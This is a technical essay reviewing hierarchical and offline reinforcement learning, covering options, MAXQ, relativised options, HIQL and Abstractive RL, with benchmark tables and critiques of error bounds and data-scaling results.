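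More data would not solve the whole problem, because distractors also slow down training. Suppose a linear model has to learn that the answer is always 1, and it also receives an irrelevant number between 0 and 1. If all weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent on infinite data raises the constant by some amount and the weight of the irrelevant number by half that amount. Later steps have to bring that weight back to zero.

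These agents collected one to three million steps of their own experience. With a fixed dataset, the same method could learn to ignore too much. If the lamp was on in every recorded episode, the data would not show that it matters, and the mask could suppress it before the agent encountered a locked door.

Reusing an abstraction in a new task carries the same risk. Walsh and colleagues propose solving several source tasks and keeping every variable that mattered in at least one. They transfer this choice of variables but not the values, which often depend on the size of the problem. They warn that with few source tasks, or an unusual target, the chosen variables may not be sufficient. Vereecken and colleagues describe abstract states by predictions of what the agent will encounter. They report that these abstractions can transfer optimal behaviour, but only to a limited extent, because a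 policy carries over only where the abstract states of two tasks overlap. They propose transferring short skills instead of whole policies.

### Options, and what each level can ignore

Such skills are usually options. An option is a temporally extended behaviour with three parts: a set of states where it can start, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. A high-level policy selects an option, a low-level policy carries it out, and the high-level policy then selects the next one.

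In the ring maze, suppose each option walks two steps to the next corner. The value of walking from a1 to a3 is then −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × V(a3) = −3.44, the same as before, but the target now uses the value of the state two steps ahead. The high-level policy reaches c3 in two decisions instead of four. On a route of 100 steps, ten-step options would reduce the high-level decisions to ten, so value estimates would pass through ten bootstrapped targets instead of 100.

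A hierarchy can also let each level ignore different details. In *Automated State Abstraction for Options using the U-Tree Algorithm*, Jonsson and Barto argue that an agent needs a separate state abstraction for each option to take full advantage of a hierarchy. Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ method, published in full in 2000, shows how much this can save.

His example is a taxi on a grid of 25 cells. It has to fetch a passenger from one of four landmarks and take them to another landmark, or back to the same one. With five possible places for the passenger (the four landmarks and the taxi) and four destinations, there are 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. There are six actions: four moves, picking up and putting down. Ordinary Q-learning therefore needs a table of 3,000 values.

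MAXQ divides the job into "get" and "put". Both use a third subtask, "navigate", which drives to a given landmark. The value of choosing a subtask is the expected reward while it runs plus the expected reward for completing the parent task afterwards, and MAXQ stores these completion values separately. The number of stored values is:

| Part of the hierarchy | All variables | Only relevant variables |
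|---|---|---|
| Rewards for the six actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Navigate: four moves, four targets | 8,000 | 400 |
| Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Top level | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

Navigation needs only the taxi's position and its target, so 25 × 4 × 4 = 400 values are enough. The top level needs only the passenger's starting landmark and destination, because the taxi is always at the starting landmark after "get". This takes 4 × 4 = 16 values.

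Abstraction cuts the number of values the hierarchy needs from more than four times as many as ordinary Q-learning to about a fifth as many. Dietterich's experiments also showed that abstraction was important for MAXQ to learn well. But he chose the subtasks by hand, and that choice, together with the rules of the problem, determines which variables are relevant. For example, if carrying a passenger slowed the taxi down, navigation would have to account for whether someone was on board.

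### Turn at the corner ahead

The option "go to a3" leads to only one corner, so an agent that walks clockwise round the ring needs a separate option for each of the four corners and has to learn each from its own data. "Walk to the corner ahead and turn right" is a single option that works on all four sides. If the recorded walks are good on the left side of the maze and poor on the right, the agent can learn this option on the left and use it on the right.

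In *Relativized Options*, Ravindran and Barto formally define a relativised option as a single policy for a small decision process, together with a transformation that translates the current situation into that process and the chosen action back. The transformation is an MDP homomorphism that has to hold only in the states where the option operates.

In their example, five similar rooms open onto a corridor, and the agent has to collect an object from each. Because the rooms face different ways, the building as a whole has no useful symmetry. But one option, "get the object and leave the room", works in all five. Its decision process has 10 × 10 positions and a variable for whether the agent has the object, which gives at most 200 states. The option's actions are translated to match each room's orientation, so when its policy chooses east, the agent moves west in one room and north in another.

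The agent must find out which transformation fits each room. Ravindran and Barto give it eight candidate rotations and reflections, each with a starting probability of 1/8. After every step, the agent multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the observed move under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two equally probable candidates remain, and the agent makes a move that has a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. The first candidate's probability rises to 0.9, and another such move raises it to about 0.99.

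In one room, the correct rotation reached a probability of 1.0 by the tenth update. Agents that had to find the transformations learned about as fast as those that already knew them. An agent with only the basic actions began to improve only after 30,000 iterations. But the rooms were perfect copies, and Ravindran and Barto acknowledge that wrong choices in this environment did no lasting harm. They also tried a game where the rooms differed and moving robots got in the way, which raised the number of candidate transformations to 40. A modified version of the method still performed adequately.

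An offline learner could apply the same calculation to recorded steps through a room. For a room missing from the dataset, it would have to choose a transformation based on what the agent observes on arrival, or try several at test time.

### One value function and two policies

Hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL), which Seohong Park and three colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a two-level policy from a fixed dataset without hand-made subtasks. The method has three learned parts.

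The first is a goal-conditioned value function V(s, g). HIQL trains it with the expectile loss from IQL but leaves out the actions, so the target is the reward plus γV(s′, g). HIQL can therefore learn values from recordings without actions, but in a random environment the values can credit lucky outcomes to good decisions. An encoder compresses the goal into a short code before passing it to the value function, and the two are trained together.

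The second part is the high-level policy. From a recorded state sₜ, it learns to propose the code of the state that the trajectory reached k steps later. The weight of each example is

exp(β(V(sₜ₊ₖ, g) − V(sₜ, g)))

so waypoints that bring the agent closer to the goal count for more.

The third part is the low-level policy, which learns to output the recorded action when given that waypoint as its goal. Here the weight is exp(β(V(sₜ₊₁, sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ))). When the agent acts, the high-level policy outputs a code for a waypoint and the low-level policy chooses an action that leads towards it.

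All the weights come from the same value function, so the hierarchy adds no information about values. It helps by comparing values that are easier to tell apart. Suppose the goal is 100 steps away along a corridor, and each estimated distance has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the true distance. A flat policy must compare a cell 99 steps from the goal with one 101 steps away. The true distances differ by 2, but the error in the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 14, so the policy picks the wrong direction 44% of the time.

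With k = 10, the high-level policy compares waypoints 90 and 110 steps from the goal. The error is about the same size, but the true difference is now 20, so the policy chooses wrongly only 8% of the time. The low-level policy compares cells 9 and 11 steps from the waypoint, where the errors are much smaller, and is also wrong 8% of the time. The chance that at least one policy is wrong is at most 16%.

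This calculation depends on the errors being independent. If a network overestimates the distances from neighbouring cells by the same amount, their order stays correct and a flat policy can still choose between them. The hierarchy also doesn't shorten the horizon of the value function, which still learns by bootstrapping one step at a time. Both policies receive the full state, so HIQL does not build in the kind of state abstraction that reduces what MAXQ has to learn in the taxi problem.

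### Features that survive a change of goal

A hierarchy can also shape the representation without controlling the agent. The successor representation describes a state by the discounted visits that an agent starting there will make to every state, much like an occupancy measure. The state's value is the sum of these visits, each multiplied by the reward in the state visited, so if only the rewards change, the agent can calculate new values at once. But if an agent in a1 has learned to walk through a3 to c3 and the goal moves to c1, it should walk east instead, and the old discounted visits to a2, a3 and b3 no longer apply.

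Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, calculate the expected visits to each state under a high-level policy that chooses among options as well as single actions. The best single steps often change with the goal, but a plan such as leaving through a particular door changes less.

They tested this in a maze of four rooms. Agents learned to reach a goal 10 steps from the start, then a second goal 18 steps away. Relative to their first task, agents with hierarchical features needed significantly fewer episodes to learn the second than agents with the ordinary successor representation. Their features also changed significantly less. All agents could use the same eight options, so the advantage must come from the representation rather than from access to longer actions. The hierarchical features still worked better when agents had to construct their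 options during learning.

Yu and Lengyel also compressed the hierarchical features into a few non-negative components, many of which were active in a limited area, often around the doorways. Agents that used these components learned new goals faster than agents that used compressed ordinary features. An established method that stores several policies and picks the best at each step did about as well, and it did better still when combined with hierarchical features.

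The evidence comes from small environments where the agent keeps a table of states, and the strongest transfer results are for tasks that share the same walls and moves. The features therefore help with a new goal in a familiar maze but, unlike a relativised option, do not let an agent reuse what it learned in one room in another room of the same shape.

### Other explanations for the gains

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested the possible benefits of hierarchy separately in simulated locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks. Most of the advantage came from better exploration. An agent that pursues one waypoint for several steps travels further than one that changes direction at random, and so finds rewards sooner. Non-hierarchical agents given exploration methods that imitate this behaviour performed about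 as well as hierarchical ones.

Yu and Lengyel's experiments partly support this. In randomly generated mazes without rewards, agents that used the hierarchical representation to seek out new states explored more of the maze than agents that used the ordinary one, and the gap was wider in larger mazes.

But exploration cannot explain an advantage in offline learning, where every method receives the same data. If HIQL outperforms a flat method on a fixed dataset, the reason must be how it learns or represents its policy. Two papers from 2025 treat long horizons as a problem for offline learning but try to solve it without a hierarchy.

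In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, John Zhou and Jonathan Kao use waypoints to train a single policy. They first train a policy for nearby goals. They then train the final policy to choose the same action for a distant goal as the first policy chooses for a waypoint on the way, giving more weight to waypoints that make good progress. In the corridor example, the policy for a goal 100 steps away would learn from the policy for a waypoint 10 steps away, which is wrong 8% of the time instead of 44%. This trains the policy towards planning invariance, the property that Myers and colleagues use in their doubling argument. Zhou and Kao report that the method matches or beats the best earlier ones on a range of walking and manipulation tasks. The result suggests that an agent doesn't need a high-level policy at test time, although this agent still learned from waypoints during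 training.

Transitive RL, by Park and three colleagues, changes how the agent learns values. It estimates the distance from state s to goal g by adding the distances from s to a waypoint and from there to g, and prefers waypoints that make this sum small. To avoid unreliable combinations, it takes the waypoint from the same recorded trajectory as s and g. A route of 1,024 steps needs ten rounds of doubling, whereas one-step bootstrapping needs about a thousand successive updates. Transitive RL reports better results than earlier offline methods on very long tasks, and attributes this partly to less accumulated error.

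Fewer rounds do not guarantee a smaller error, though. If every update adds 0.1 to a distance, a two-step estimate is 0.1 too long, a four-step estimate is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 too long, and a 1,024-step estimate is 102.3 too long. One-step bootstrapping with the same error per update gives the same total. The advantage must therefore have another source, such as smaller errors in each update or faster spread of information through the data.

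Both flat methods are serious competitors to HIQL because they address the same difficulty of judging distant goals. They compete less directly with MAXQ or relativised options, because neither a waypoint nor a faster way of adding up distances helps a learner work out what to ignore. In the taxi problem, for example, the same 400 navigation values serve every passenger and destination because navigation depends on neither.

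## The case that hierarchical representations make up for poor coverage

Wibault and colleagues argue that a learned hierarchy can save data in offline learning, much as Dietterich's hand-made one saves table entries in the taxi problem, and that this helps most where the dataset contains only poor actions. They call their framework, which uses relativised options, Abstractive Reinforcement Learning (ARL). The argument has four premises:

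1. Similar situations recur across the state space. A robot in a maze has to turn many corners, on the way to many goals.
2. A low-level policy with a local view can treat these situations as one. It needs to know that it should turn at the corner ahead, but not which corner that is or where the journey ends.
3. Treating the situations as one pools their data.
4. The pooled data cover the best policy better than the data from each situation alone.

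If all four hold, an agent can act well in a low-quality region by reusing good actions recorded elsewhere. A flat policy (one without a hierarchy) could do the same if its network happened to generalise in the right way. But methods such as AWR train it to imitate the best actions recorded in each state, even if those are poor.

The October follow-up, *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the idea with a walking robot whose state consists of a pose and a position. For one combination of pose, position and goal, the only action in the dataset keeps the robot on the spot. The dataset also has a case where the robot started from the same position in a different pose and walked two metres down, towards the goal. The robot can't copy the action from that case, because its joints were in different positions. But the high-level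 policy ignores the pose, so it can still learn the option "two metres down" from it.

The action comes from a third case, in another part of the maze, where the robot had the original pose and walked two metres down towards a different goal. The low-level policy ignores position, so it can use this example. Together, the two levels produce an action that never appears in the dataset for that state and goal.

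### The error bounds

For a flat policy trained on N transitions, Wibault and colleagues give an error bound proportional to

√( S G A C / ((1 − γ)³ N) )

where S, G and A are the numbers of states, goals and actions, and C is the concentrability coefficient. For a hierarchical policy whose options last n steps, the bound is proportional to

√( K_h Ω C_h / ((1 − γⁿ)³ N) ) + √( K_l A n³ C_l / N )

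The first term belongs to the high level and the second to the low level. Ω is the number of options. K_h is the number of groups after merging state-goal pairs that require the same option, and K_l is the number after merging state-option pairs that require the same action. C_h and C_l are the concentrability coefficients after merging.

The paper claims that a hierarchy reduces four quantities. The horizon is shorter at the high level, because the discount factor there is γⁿ instead of γ. There are fewer groups than there were separate pairs, and fewer options, since "turn at the corner ahead" replaces a separate option for each corner. Merging also lowers the concentrability coefficients.

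We can compare these effects with numbers for the walking robot. Suppose it has 100 poses, 100 positions, 10 actions and 25-step options, that any position can be the goal, and that γ = 0.99. An absolute option names one of the 100 positions, while a relative option names one of eight directions. With merging, the high level ignores the pose and the low level ignores the position, so K_h = 100 × 100 and K_l = 100 × 8. If we leave coverage aside by setting every coefficient to 1, the bound is 1/√N times the following numbers:

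| Policy | High level | Low level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | – | – | 3,160,000 |
| Hierarchical, absolute options, no merging | 95,000 | 395,000 | 491,000 |
| Hierarchical, relative options, with merging | 2,700 | 11,200 | 13,900 |

Hierarchy alone lowers the bound by a factor of about 6, and relative options and merging lower it by a further factor of 35. The factor of 6 is too large because the formula counts a whole option as no more than one step, while a 25-step option amounts to about 22 steps after discounting. Multiplying the high-level terms by 22 gives totals of 2.5 million without merging and 71,000 with it. Hierarchy alone then improves little on the flat policy, which supports the paper's emphasis on abstraction.

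However, the bound has no term for mistaken merging. The derivation merges two pairs only if the best policy does the same thing in both, so every merger is correct by definition. A learner that knew which pairs meet this condition would already know most of the best policy. With four possible moves and a single best move in each case, for example, there are at most four low-level groups, and the learner only has to match each group to its move. In practice, a designer can hide the robot's position from the low level without knowing the best policy, but the merged situations may then require different actions.

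Merging by best action also discards values, as in the example of the two chests, and Wibault and colleagues warn in a footnote against using the same groups for value functions. Yet their derivation substitutes the number of groups into a formula for ordinary decision processes without proving that the merged groups form such a process. They present the bound as motivation, and we should not read it as a guarantee for their algorithms.

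They also write that, with a fixed dataset, a hierarchical policy with separate representations is the only way to reduce the error. This claim is too strong, because their appendix shows that merging also reduces the data a flat policy needs. The follow-up calls such a hierarchy "one way". The advantage of a hierarchy is that each level can ignore something different, whereas a flat policy for the robot needs the pose, the position and the goal at once.

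### Ten corners, one of them badly covered

Suppose the best policy turns right at ten equivalent corners, and each of these turns makes up 2% of its visits. Nine of the turns also make up 2% each of the dataset's transitions, but the tenth makes up only 0.02%. The ratio of the policy's share to the dataset's share is 1 for the nine turns and 100 for the tenth, so the concentrability coefficient is 100.

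If we merge the corners, the turn makes up 20% of the policy's visits and 18.02% of the dataset. The ratio falls to about 1.11, which has the same effect on the bound as 90 times as much data. With 100,000 transitions, the agent has 18,020 examples of the turn to draw on at the tenth corner, instead of 20.

Merging cannot raise the coefficient in this calculation. If the dataset's share is at least a hundredth of the policy's share at every corner, then the dataset's total is also at least a hundredth of the policy's total.

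But a learner that bootstraps through merged states may not benefit from the lower ratio. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) study how to evaluate a fixed policy when the learner can't distinguish states that have equal values but different transitions. They show that the amount of data required depends on the coefficient of a merged process, whose transitions are averages over the recorded states. In their example, the original coefficient grows no faster than H³, where H is the number of steps, while the merged one grows exponentially in H. This shows that merging states can make learning harder, though it doesn't contradict ARL's inequality because it concerns states merged by value.

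Now suppose that the tenth corner needs a left turn, and that the low level receives the same input there as at the other nine. The merged data contain 18,000 right turns and 20 left turns. A policy that imitates them will turn left at the tenth corner about 0.1% of the time. With a hundred times as much data in the same proportions, the policy would be just as bad. Even if the dataset contained as many examples from the tenth corner as from each of the others, the policy would turn left there only 10% of the time. Without merging, the original 20 examples could have been enough to learn the left turn.

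The high level can avoid this mistake by choosing a different option at the tenth corner. If it selects "turn left", the low level can learn from left turns elsewhere. But some options require different actions in different places. An agent told to reach a point two metres ahead can walk straight there if the way is clear, but has to go round if there is a wall.

### Two ways to learn relative options

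Wibault and colleagues propose two algorithms, both based on HIQL, which trains its waypoint codes together with its single value function. In the ring maze, a2 and b1 are both one step from a1, so they have the same value as waypoints. A code trained only to predict values could therefore be the same for both, although reaching one requires a move north and reaching the other a move east.

The first algorithm, ARLi, learns relative options implicitly. It has separate value functions for the two levels, so that each can have its own inputs and discount factor. At the low level, it learns V_l(s, w) and Q_l(s, w, a) for reaching a nearby waypoint w, using IQL. An encoder φ turns the state and waypoint into a code of ten numbers. The low-level policy and the encoder learn together by maximising the AWR objective

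E[ exp(α(Q_l(s, w, a) − V_l(s, w))) × log π_l(a | s, φ(s, w)) ]

The code has to help the policy predict actions, so waypoints that require different actions from the same state need different codes. State-waypoint pairs that require similar actions can share a code.

The high-level policy learns to output codes much as in HIQL, from waypoints 100 steps ahead for a humanoid robot and 25 steps ahead for all other tasks. When the agent acts, this policy outputs a new code at every step.

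In ARLi, the low-level policy still receives the full state, so it can take the agent's position into account. The algorithm makes pooling easier but doesn't require it, which in Wilson's terms is a soft bias rather than a restriction. The policy can therefore learn exceptions such as the tenth corner, but it may also learn separate behaviour for corners that are equivalent.

The second algorithm, ARLe, makes the options explicitly relative. Its low-level value function, V_l(w − s), receives only the displacement from the state to the waypoint, so it must give equal displacements the same value wherever they occur. The encoder also receives only the displacement, but the critic and the low-level policy still receive the full state.

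In the ring maze, this value function can't distinguish trips that have the same displacement but different lengths. Going from a1 to a3 and going from b1 to b3 both end two cells north of the start, but the first takes two steps and the second takes four because of the wall in the middle. With γ = 0.9, the true values are −1.90 and −3.44. Going from c1 to c3 is also worth −1.90, so if V_l settles at the average of the three, it gives −2.41 for all of them, however much data it has.

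This changes how much each example counts, but not the order of the actions in b1, since the algorithm subtracts the same V_l from all of them. With α = 3, a good first move from b1 has a weight of about 0.05, compared with 4.7 for a good first move from a1. A network trained on both will therefore learn mostly from a1. Wibault and colleagues acknowledge that walls cause this problem, but accept the loss of information in the value function because the policy can still take its position into account.

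### Results on OGBench

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard set of simulated environments and fixed datasets for offline goal-conditioned learning. In the maze tasks, a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid has to reach a given place. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm moves cubes, presses buttons to produce a pattern, or rearranges a scene with a drawer, a window, buttons and a cube. The "stitch" datasets for the mazes contain only short trajectories of at most four blocks, while the start and goal of a test in the giant maze can be up to 30 blocks apart (*Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, 2025).

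Wibault and colleagues tested their algorithms on 15 of the harder tasks. They trained each method with four random seeds and tested it on five goals per task. The table gives success rates in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals. All the mazes are the giant size except the one with teleporters.

| Task | Flat IQL | HIQL | ARLi | ARLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze, navigate | 0 ± 0 | 55 ± 11 | 48 ± 8 | 16 ± 2 |
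| Ant maze, navigate | 0 ± 0 | 38 ± 3 | 48 ± 3 | 42 ± 4 |
| Ant maze, stitch | 0 ± 0 | 7 ± 7 | 32 ± 7 | 21 ± 1 |
| Ant maze with teleporters, stitch | 49 ± 2 | 29 ± 4 | 36 ± 5 | 41 ± 4 |
| Humanoid maze, navigate | 1 ± 1 | 22 ± 11 | 49 ± 6 | 38 ± 4 |
| Humanoid maze, stitch | 0 ± 0 | 4 ± 3 | 13 ± 2 | 10 ± 3 |
| Two cubes | 50 ± 3 | 2 ± 0 | 53 ± 2 | 67 ± 3 |
| Three cubes | 11 ± 2 | 7 ± 3 | 14 ± 2 | 15 ± 3 |
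| Button puzzle, 3 × 3 | 100 ± 0 | 27 ± 8 | 86 ± 14 | 44 ± 25 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 4 | 30 ± 3 | 49 ± 27 | 78 ± 11 | 88 ± 6 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 15 ± 3 | 17 ± 3 | 18 ± 3 | 14 ± 7 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 13 ± 1 | 0 ± 0 | 14 ± 7 | 9 ± 9 |
| Scene | 13 ± 2 | 12 ± 3 | 24 ± 3 | 21 ± 3 |

No method got above 1% on the two tasks missing from the table, the point maze with stitch data and a task with four cubes. Over all 15 tasks, IQL averages 19%, HIQL 18%, ARLi 34% and ARLe 28%.

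ARLi more than doubled HIQL's success rate in the humanoid maze with navigate data, and their confidence intervals are far apart. On the 4 × 4 puzzle, HIQL's results varied so much that its interval overlaps with ARLi's, though not with ARLe's. These intervals are rough because each method had only four training runs.

The averages also hide large differences between goals. On the 4 × 5 puzzle, ARLi reached the first goal 90% of the time and never reached the other four. In the point maze with navigate data, its success rates for the five goals ranged from 8% to 96%. It did much worse than HIQL on two of those goals, although both learned from the same dataset.

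ARLe scored 16% in the point maze, against HIQL's 55%. Wibault and colleagues explain that sharing values between equal displacements can hurt performance when the state has only two dimensions and the data are dense. They also suspect that expanding a two-dimensional displacement into a ten-dimensional code adds noise. In a post about the paper, Wibault calls ARLe's representation "too lossy" and says that such a rigid constraint will not scale. She presents the algorithm as a proof of concept.

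Flat IQL was best in the maze with teleporters, where the outcome of a move is partly random. The high-level value function in both ARL algorithms does not depend on actions, so, like HIQL, it tends to credit lucky outcomes to good decisions. HIQL has this weakness at both levels, which may explain why it did worse than the ARL algorithms.

The paper suggests several other causes for the tasks where every method did poorly. The high-level value function may be inaccurate over long distances. The high-level policy is a Gaussian, which represents two equally good routes badly because it has only one peak. Training may also have been too short for the larger datasets.

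The point maze with stitch data suggests that poor coverage is not the whole explanation. Short recorded walks through similar corridors should suit relative options, yet both ARL algorithms scored zero. According to *OGBench*, one of its six reference methods succeeded 50% of the time on this task, so the dataset must contain enough information to reach many of the goals.

### What made the difference

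ARLi has a second value function, unlike HIQL, and trains the codes differently. To separate the effects of these changes, Wibault and colleagues also tested two versions of HIQL, each with two value functions. One uses waypoints without a code, and the other trains the code with the low-level value function.

| Method | Humanoid maze, navigate | Two cubes | Puzzle, 3 × 3 | Puzzle, 4 × 4 | Average of 15 tasks |
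|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL | 22 | 2 | 27 | 49 | 18 |
| Two value functions, plain waypoints | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Two value functions, code trained on values | 11 | 3 | 24 | 17 | 17 |
| ARLi: two value functions, code trained on actions | 49 | 53 | 86 | 78 | 34 |

A second value function did not help by itself. Training the code on actions instead of values raised the average from 17% to 34%, and about four-fifths of that increase came from the four tasks in the table. (The low-level value function in ARLi also receives the waypoint itself and not its code, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

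This is good evidence for learning options from actions, but not necessarily for pooling. Flat IQL scored 50% with two cubes and 100% on the 3 × 3 puzzle, so the HIQL versions did worse than a flat policy on these tasks. ARLi matched flat IQL with two cubes but still fell short of it on the puzzle. One likely reason for HIQL's lower scores is that codes trained on values merge waypoints that need different actions, as with a2 and b1 in the ring maze. ARLi may therefore do better than HIQL because it merges less, not because it reuses more data. ARLi also clearly beat the flat policy in the humanoid maze and on the 4 × 4 puzzle, which is stronger evidence for ARL.

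The paper responds to questions about tuning by noting that ARLi and ARLe used settings tuned for HIQL, which if anything put them at a disadvantage. This is a fair answer for the comparison with HIQL. But the case for training on actions depends mainly on the two additional versions, which also used settings tuned for a different method.

### A second attempt at the same idea

The follow-up, Q-Shaped Options (QSO), changes how the agent learns its options. Its encoder learns from the Q functions at both levels. The low-level Q function uses the code as a goal, so waypoints that require different actions need different codes. The high-level Q function uses the code as an action, so it puts little pressure on the encoder to separate options that are equally good for reaching every goal. This makes it easier for the network to place equivalent options close together, but does not force it to.

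Wibault and colleagues also prove a condition under which the low level can safely merge waypoints. If a low-level Q function that receives only the code can reproduce the true action values exactly, then two waypoints with the same code in a state must have the same best actions there, so the policy loses nothing by using the code. A trained network meets this condition only approximately, and the follow-up's error bound again has no term for waypoints merged by mistake.

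QSO replaces the Gaussian policies with flow models, which can represent several good options at once. The high-level policy proposes 32 options and picks the one with the highest Q-value. To test the learned options separately, the researchers built a control called ASO, which trains and selects in the same way but uses plain waypoints. The success rates on six of the 11 tasks were:

| Task | ASO, plain waypoints | QSO, learned options |
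|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze, stitch | 44 | 90 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 4 | 69 | 92 |
| Three cubes | 4 | 22 |
| Ant maze, stitch | 68 | 68 |
| Ant maze with teleporters, stitch | 66 | 54 |
| Scene | 94 | 85 |

Over all 11 tasks, QSO averaged 54% (confidence interval 51% to 56%) and ASO averaged 47% (46% to 48%). This is the clearest evidence so far that learned options can help, since the two methods otherwise train their policies in the same way. The difference is very large in the humanoid maze. It is unclear why the same change made no difference in the ant maze, where the robot also has to reuse its way of walking in different places.

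The new results also cast doubt on some earlier comparisons. In May, HIQL with plain waypoints scored zero with two cubes and on the 4 × 4 puzzle, while ASO, which also uses plain waypoints, scored 68% and 69%. Many settings differ between the two papers, but weak high-level policies probably account for part of ARLi's original lead over plain waypoints. HIQL's own results changed as well, from 7% to 54% in the ant maze with stitch data and from 49% to zero on the 4 × 4 puzzle. The October comparison leaves out ARLi and ARLe, so we don't know whether they would beat ASO.

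The follow-up also revises the earlier advice to learn options from the low level. When only the low-level Q function trained the encoder, success in the ant maze fell from 68% to 38%. When only the high-level Q function trained it, success in the ant maze was 69%, but success with two cubes fell from 70% to 47%. Manipulation seems to need details that the high level would discard, while discarding them helps in the ant maze.

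One measurement tests the premise that a low-level policy can treat different places as the same. The researchers varied the robot's position and the target's position separately from the robot's height, joints and velocities, and measured how much each group of variables changed the low-level policy's output. In the ant maze, positions accounted for only 4% of the variation in QSO's output, while the other group accounted for 59%, so the premise looks realistic for this task. But the figures for ASO were almost the same, 5% and 53%, so the low-level policy did not need learned options to become mostly independent of position, probably because it trained almost entirely on nearby targets. These figures come from a single training run.

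### Whether the gains come from poorly covered regions

ARL is supposed to help where data are poor, so its advantage should grow as the data get sparser. In the May paper, Wibault and colleagues measured sparsity as the number of state dimensions divided by the size of the dataset, and compared it with each algorithm's lead over the next-best method. The lead tended to grow with sparsity for both ARLi and ARLe, but the researchers acknowledge that the correlations were weak and not statistically significant. They lacked the resources to test more than 15 tasks. Two of the HIQL versions showed stronger trends in the opposite direction.

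Results are mixed on the four tasks with the sparsest data by this measure. ARLe, which shares more between places, beat ARLi by 10 percentage points on the 4 × 4 puzzle and 14 on the two cubes, but did worse by 42 points on the 3 × 3 puzzle and 3 on the scene.

The measure also doesn't account for what the data contain. The navigate and stitch datasets for a given maze have the same number of dimensions and the same size, so they count as equally sparse, although the stitch data contain only short pieces of the routes. We therefore learn more about coverage by comparing results on the two. When stitch data replaced navigate data, ARLi's lead over the best of the four baselines rose from 0 to 12 points in the ant maze but fell from 27 to 9 in the humanoid maze. Every method had low success rates with stitch data in the humanoid maze, so the smaller lead isn't strong evidence against ARL either.

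The follow-up offers some evidence that merging takes place. Wibault and colleagues selected groups of recorded segments with similar behaviour in the ant maze and compared their codes. QSO gave similar codes to segments within a group and different codes to segments from different groups. HIQL's codes were similar both within and between groups, while plain waypoints were far apart even within a group. QSO's result is what the pooling argument requires of the options, but it doesn't show whether the agent used the pooled data where its own were poor.

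These success rates are averages over whole tasks. A direct test would thin out the data in one region of a maze, as in the RAD experiments, while leaving similar regions well covered. If pooling works as proposed, removing the data should hurt ARLi or QSO less in that region than it hurts a method with plain waypoints. A second version could change the walls so that the familiar action fails there, as the right turn does at the tenth corner. Neither paper includes such an experiment, and no other group seems to have tried one with these algorithms.

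## More data, larger networks and pretrained models as alternatives

Relativised options and symmetric networks build in someone's judgement about which differences between situations matter. Many researchers would rather leave that judgement to training. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation eventually far outperform methods that rely on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. If computing power were fixed, adding knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more power becomes available, and general methods can use it.

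The earlier estimates for the ring maze show how this can happen. Crude merging worked best with 32 returns but did worse than no merging with 320. A designer who tests an assumption only at small scale may therefore keep one that hurts performance with more data.

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, applied similar reasoning to reinforcement learning in *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021). He argues that large amounts of varied data matter more for generalisation than clever inductive biases, so the best method is whichever absorbs such data fastest. Supervised learning does this well, but online reinforcement learning is slow because it has to estimate how good a policy is from noisy returns. Measuring a robot's success rate on one task to within two percentage points can take about 2,400 trials. Offline reinforcement learning avoids these trials but relies on bootstrapping, which Jang thinks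 mixes badly with generalisation. His colleagues found CQL and a similar method harder to get working on large robotics problems than plain behavioural cloning.

Jang's alternative is to label each recorded trajectory, good or bad, with what it achieved, train a policy to imitate them all, and then request the best result. In the earlier example of ten visits to b3, only the two that went east have a return of −1. A policy that takes the desired return as an input can learn this, so it goes east in b3 when the input is −1.

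Sutton assumes that computation will grow, and Jang assumes that data will. An offline learner may have plenty of computation, but its dataset is fixed. The case against built-in assumptions is therefore strongest where someone can still collect more data, and we can test it there first.

### A billion transitions

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested how much more data alone can improve offline learning. They generated up to a billion transitions for each of four hard OGBench tasks, a thousand times as many as in a typical dataset. The tasks were rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm, solving two button puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and steering a humanoid across a giant maze.

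The researchers also removed other difficulties by giving the agents exact states and goals instead of camera images, and by dropping some test goals that might have required generalising beyond the data. Standard methods did well on easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, using data from the same scripts, which suggests that the scripts cover the necessary behaviour.

The table gives percentage success rates with 100 million transitions. SAC+BC learns values by bootstrapping. Like DDPG+BC, it penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones. The contrastive method learns which goals tend to follow a state and action, without bootstrapping.

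| Method | Horizon it shortens | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| IQL | None | 0 | 20 | 13 | 17 |
| Contrastive | None | 0 | 15 | 2 | 76 |
| SAC+BC | None | 0 | 19 | 14 | 36 |
| SAC+BC with n-step returns | Values | 0 | 71 | 21 | 91 |
| Hierarchical cloning | Policy | 26 | 6 | 4 | 27 |
| HIQL | Policy | 8 | 9 | 9 | 76 |
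| SHARSA | Both | 36 | 96 | 64 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | Both | 22 | 94 | 72 | 68 |

On the 20-button puzzle, IQL averaged 20% across the five test goals with 10 million transitions, 20% with 100 million and 19% with a billion. With each amount of data, it reached the first goal almost every time and never reached the other four.

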